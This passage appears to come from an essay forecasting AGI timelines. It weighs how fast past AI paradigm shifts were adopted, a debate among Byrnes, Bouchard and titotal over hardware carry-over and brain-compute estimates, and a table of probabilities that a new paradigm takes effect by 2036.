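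Each side can find an example that supports its view. From first publication to general adoption, the five shifts discussed most often took 17, 33, 7, 5 and 3 years, so three of the five took seven years or less. The delays seem to be shrinking partly because slow recent ideas haven't been counted yet, such as an idea from 2015 that needs twenty years to mature. General adoption is also much easier to reach than AGI. The record supports Byrnes in rejecting a probability near zero, but it gives no good reason to go as high as 50%.

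They also disagreed about how much of today's equipment would carry over. The commenter titotal pointed out that developers have tuned it for the current paradigm, and that a new one would probably run into other bottlenecks. Titotal compared expecting today's equipment to make a new paradigm instant to expecting the computers behind Google's search engine to have made LLMs instant in 2020. Byrnes granted that only some of it would help. His examples were general tools for running software on many machines, which programmers built for the "big data" projects of the early 2010s and which later sped up work on deep learning. Bouchard agreed about such general tools but was much more doubtful about software written specifically for neural networks.

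In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that anyone who expects a slow build-up has to name a bottleneck that lets a new paradigm produce impressive results and then keeps it from reaching superintelligence. Computing power is the obvious candidate, but estimates of how much is needed vary widely. Bouchard cites a common figure for the brain of 10¹⁸ operations a second, about as many as one of the world's top three supercomputers performs. The lifetime estimate from the other discussion is about 3 × 10¹⁴ a second if a lifetime of learning lasts thirty years, some 3,000 times less. A training run that costs $200,000 on the lower estimate would cost around $600 million at Bouchard's figure, and very few organisations could afford to repeat it until it worked. Byrnes thinks the brain needs much less computation than today's LLMs use, in which case computing power would not be a bottleneck.

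The next table combines a delay with the unknown-rate formula. If a shift takes two years to have its full effect, it has to arrive within eight years to have that effect within ten.

| List | No delay | 2 years | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 36% | 31% | 21% | 13% |
| Inclusive | 59% | 52% | 38% | 25% |
| Recent | 66% | 60% | 46% | 32% |

The table gives the chance that a shift arrives and takes effect by 2036. The assumed delay between arrival and effect changes the figures about as much as the choice of list does. The lists date each shift by its first striking result, such as the transformer's success at translation in 2017, so the delay excludes any years the idea spent in obscurity before that. Byrnes guesses that AGI would arrive zero to two years after a new system visibly outdoes LLMs. But the transformer wasn't visibly ahead of everything else in 2017, so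 even on his view the delay in the table should probably be longer than two years.
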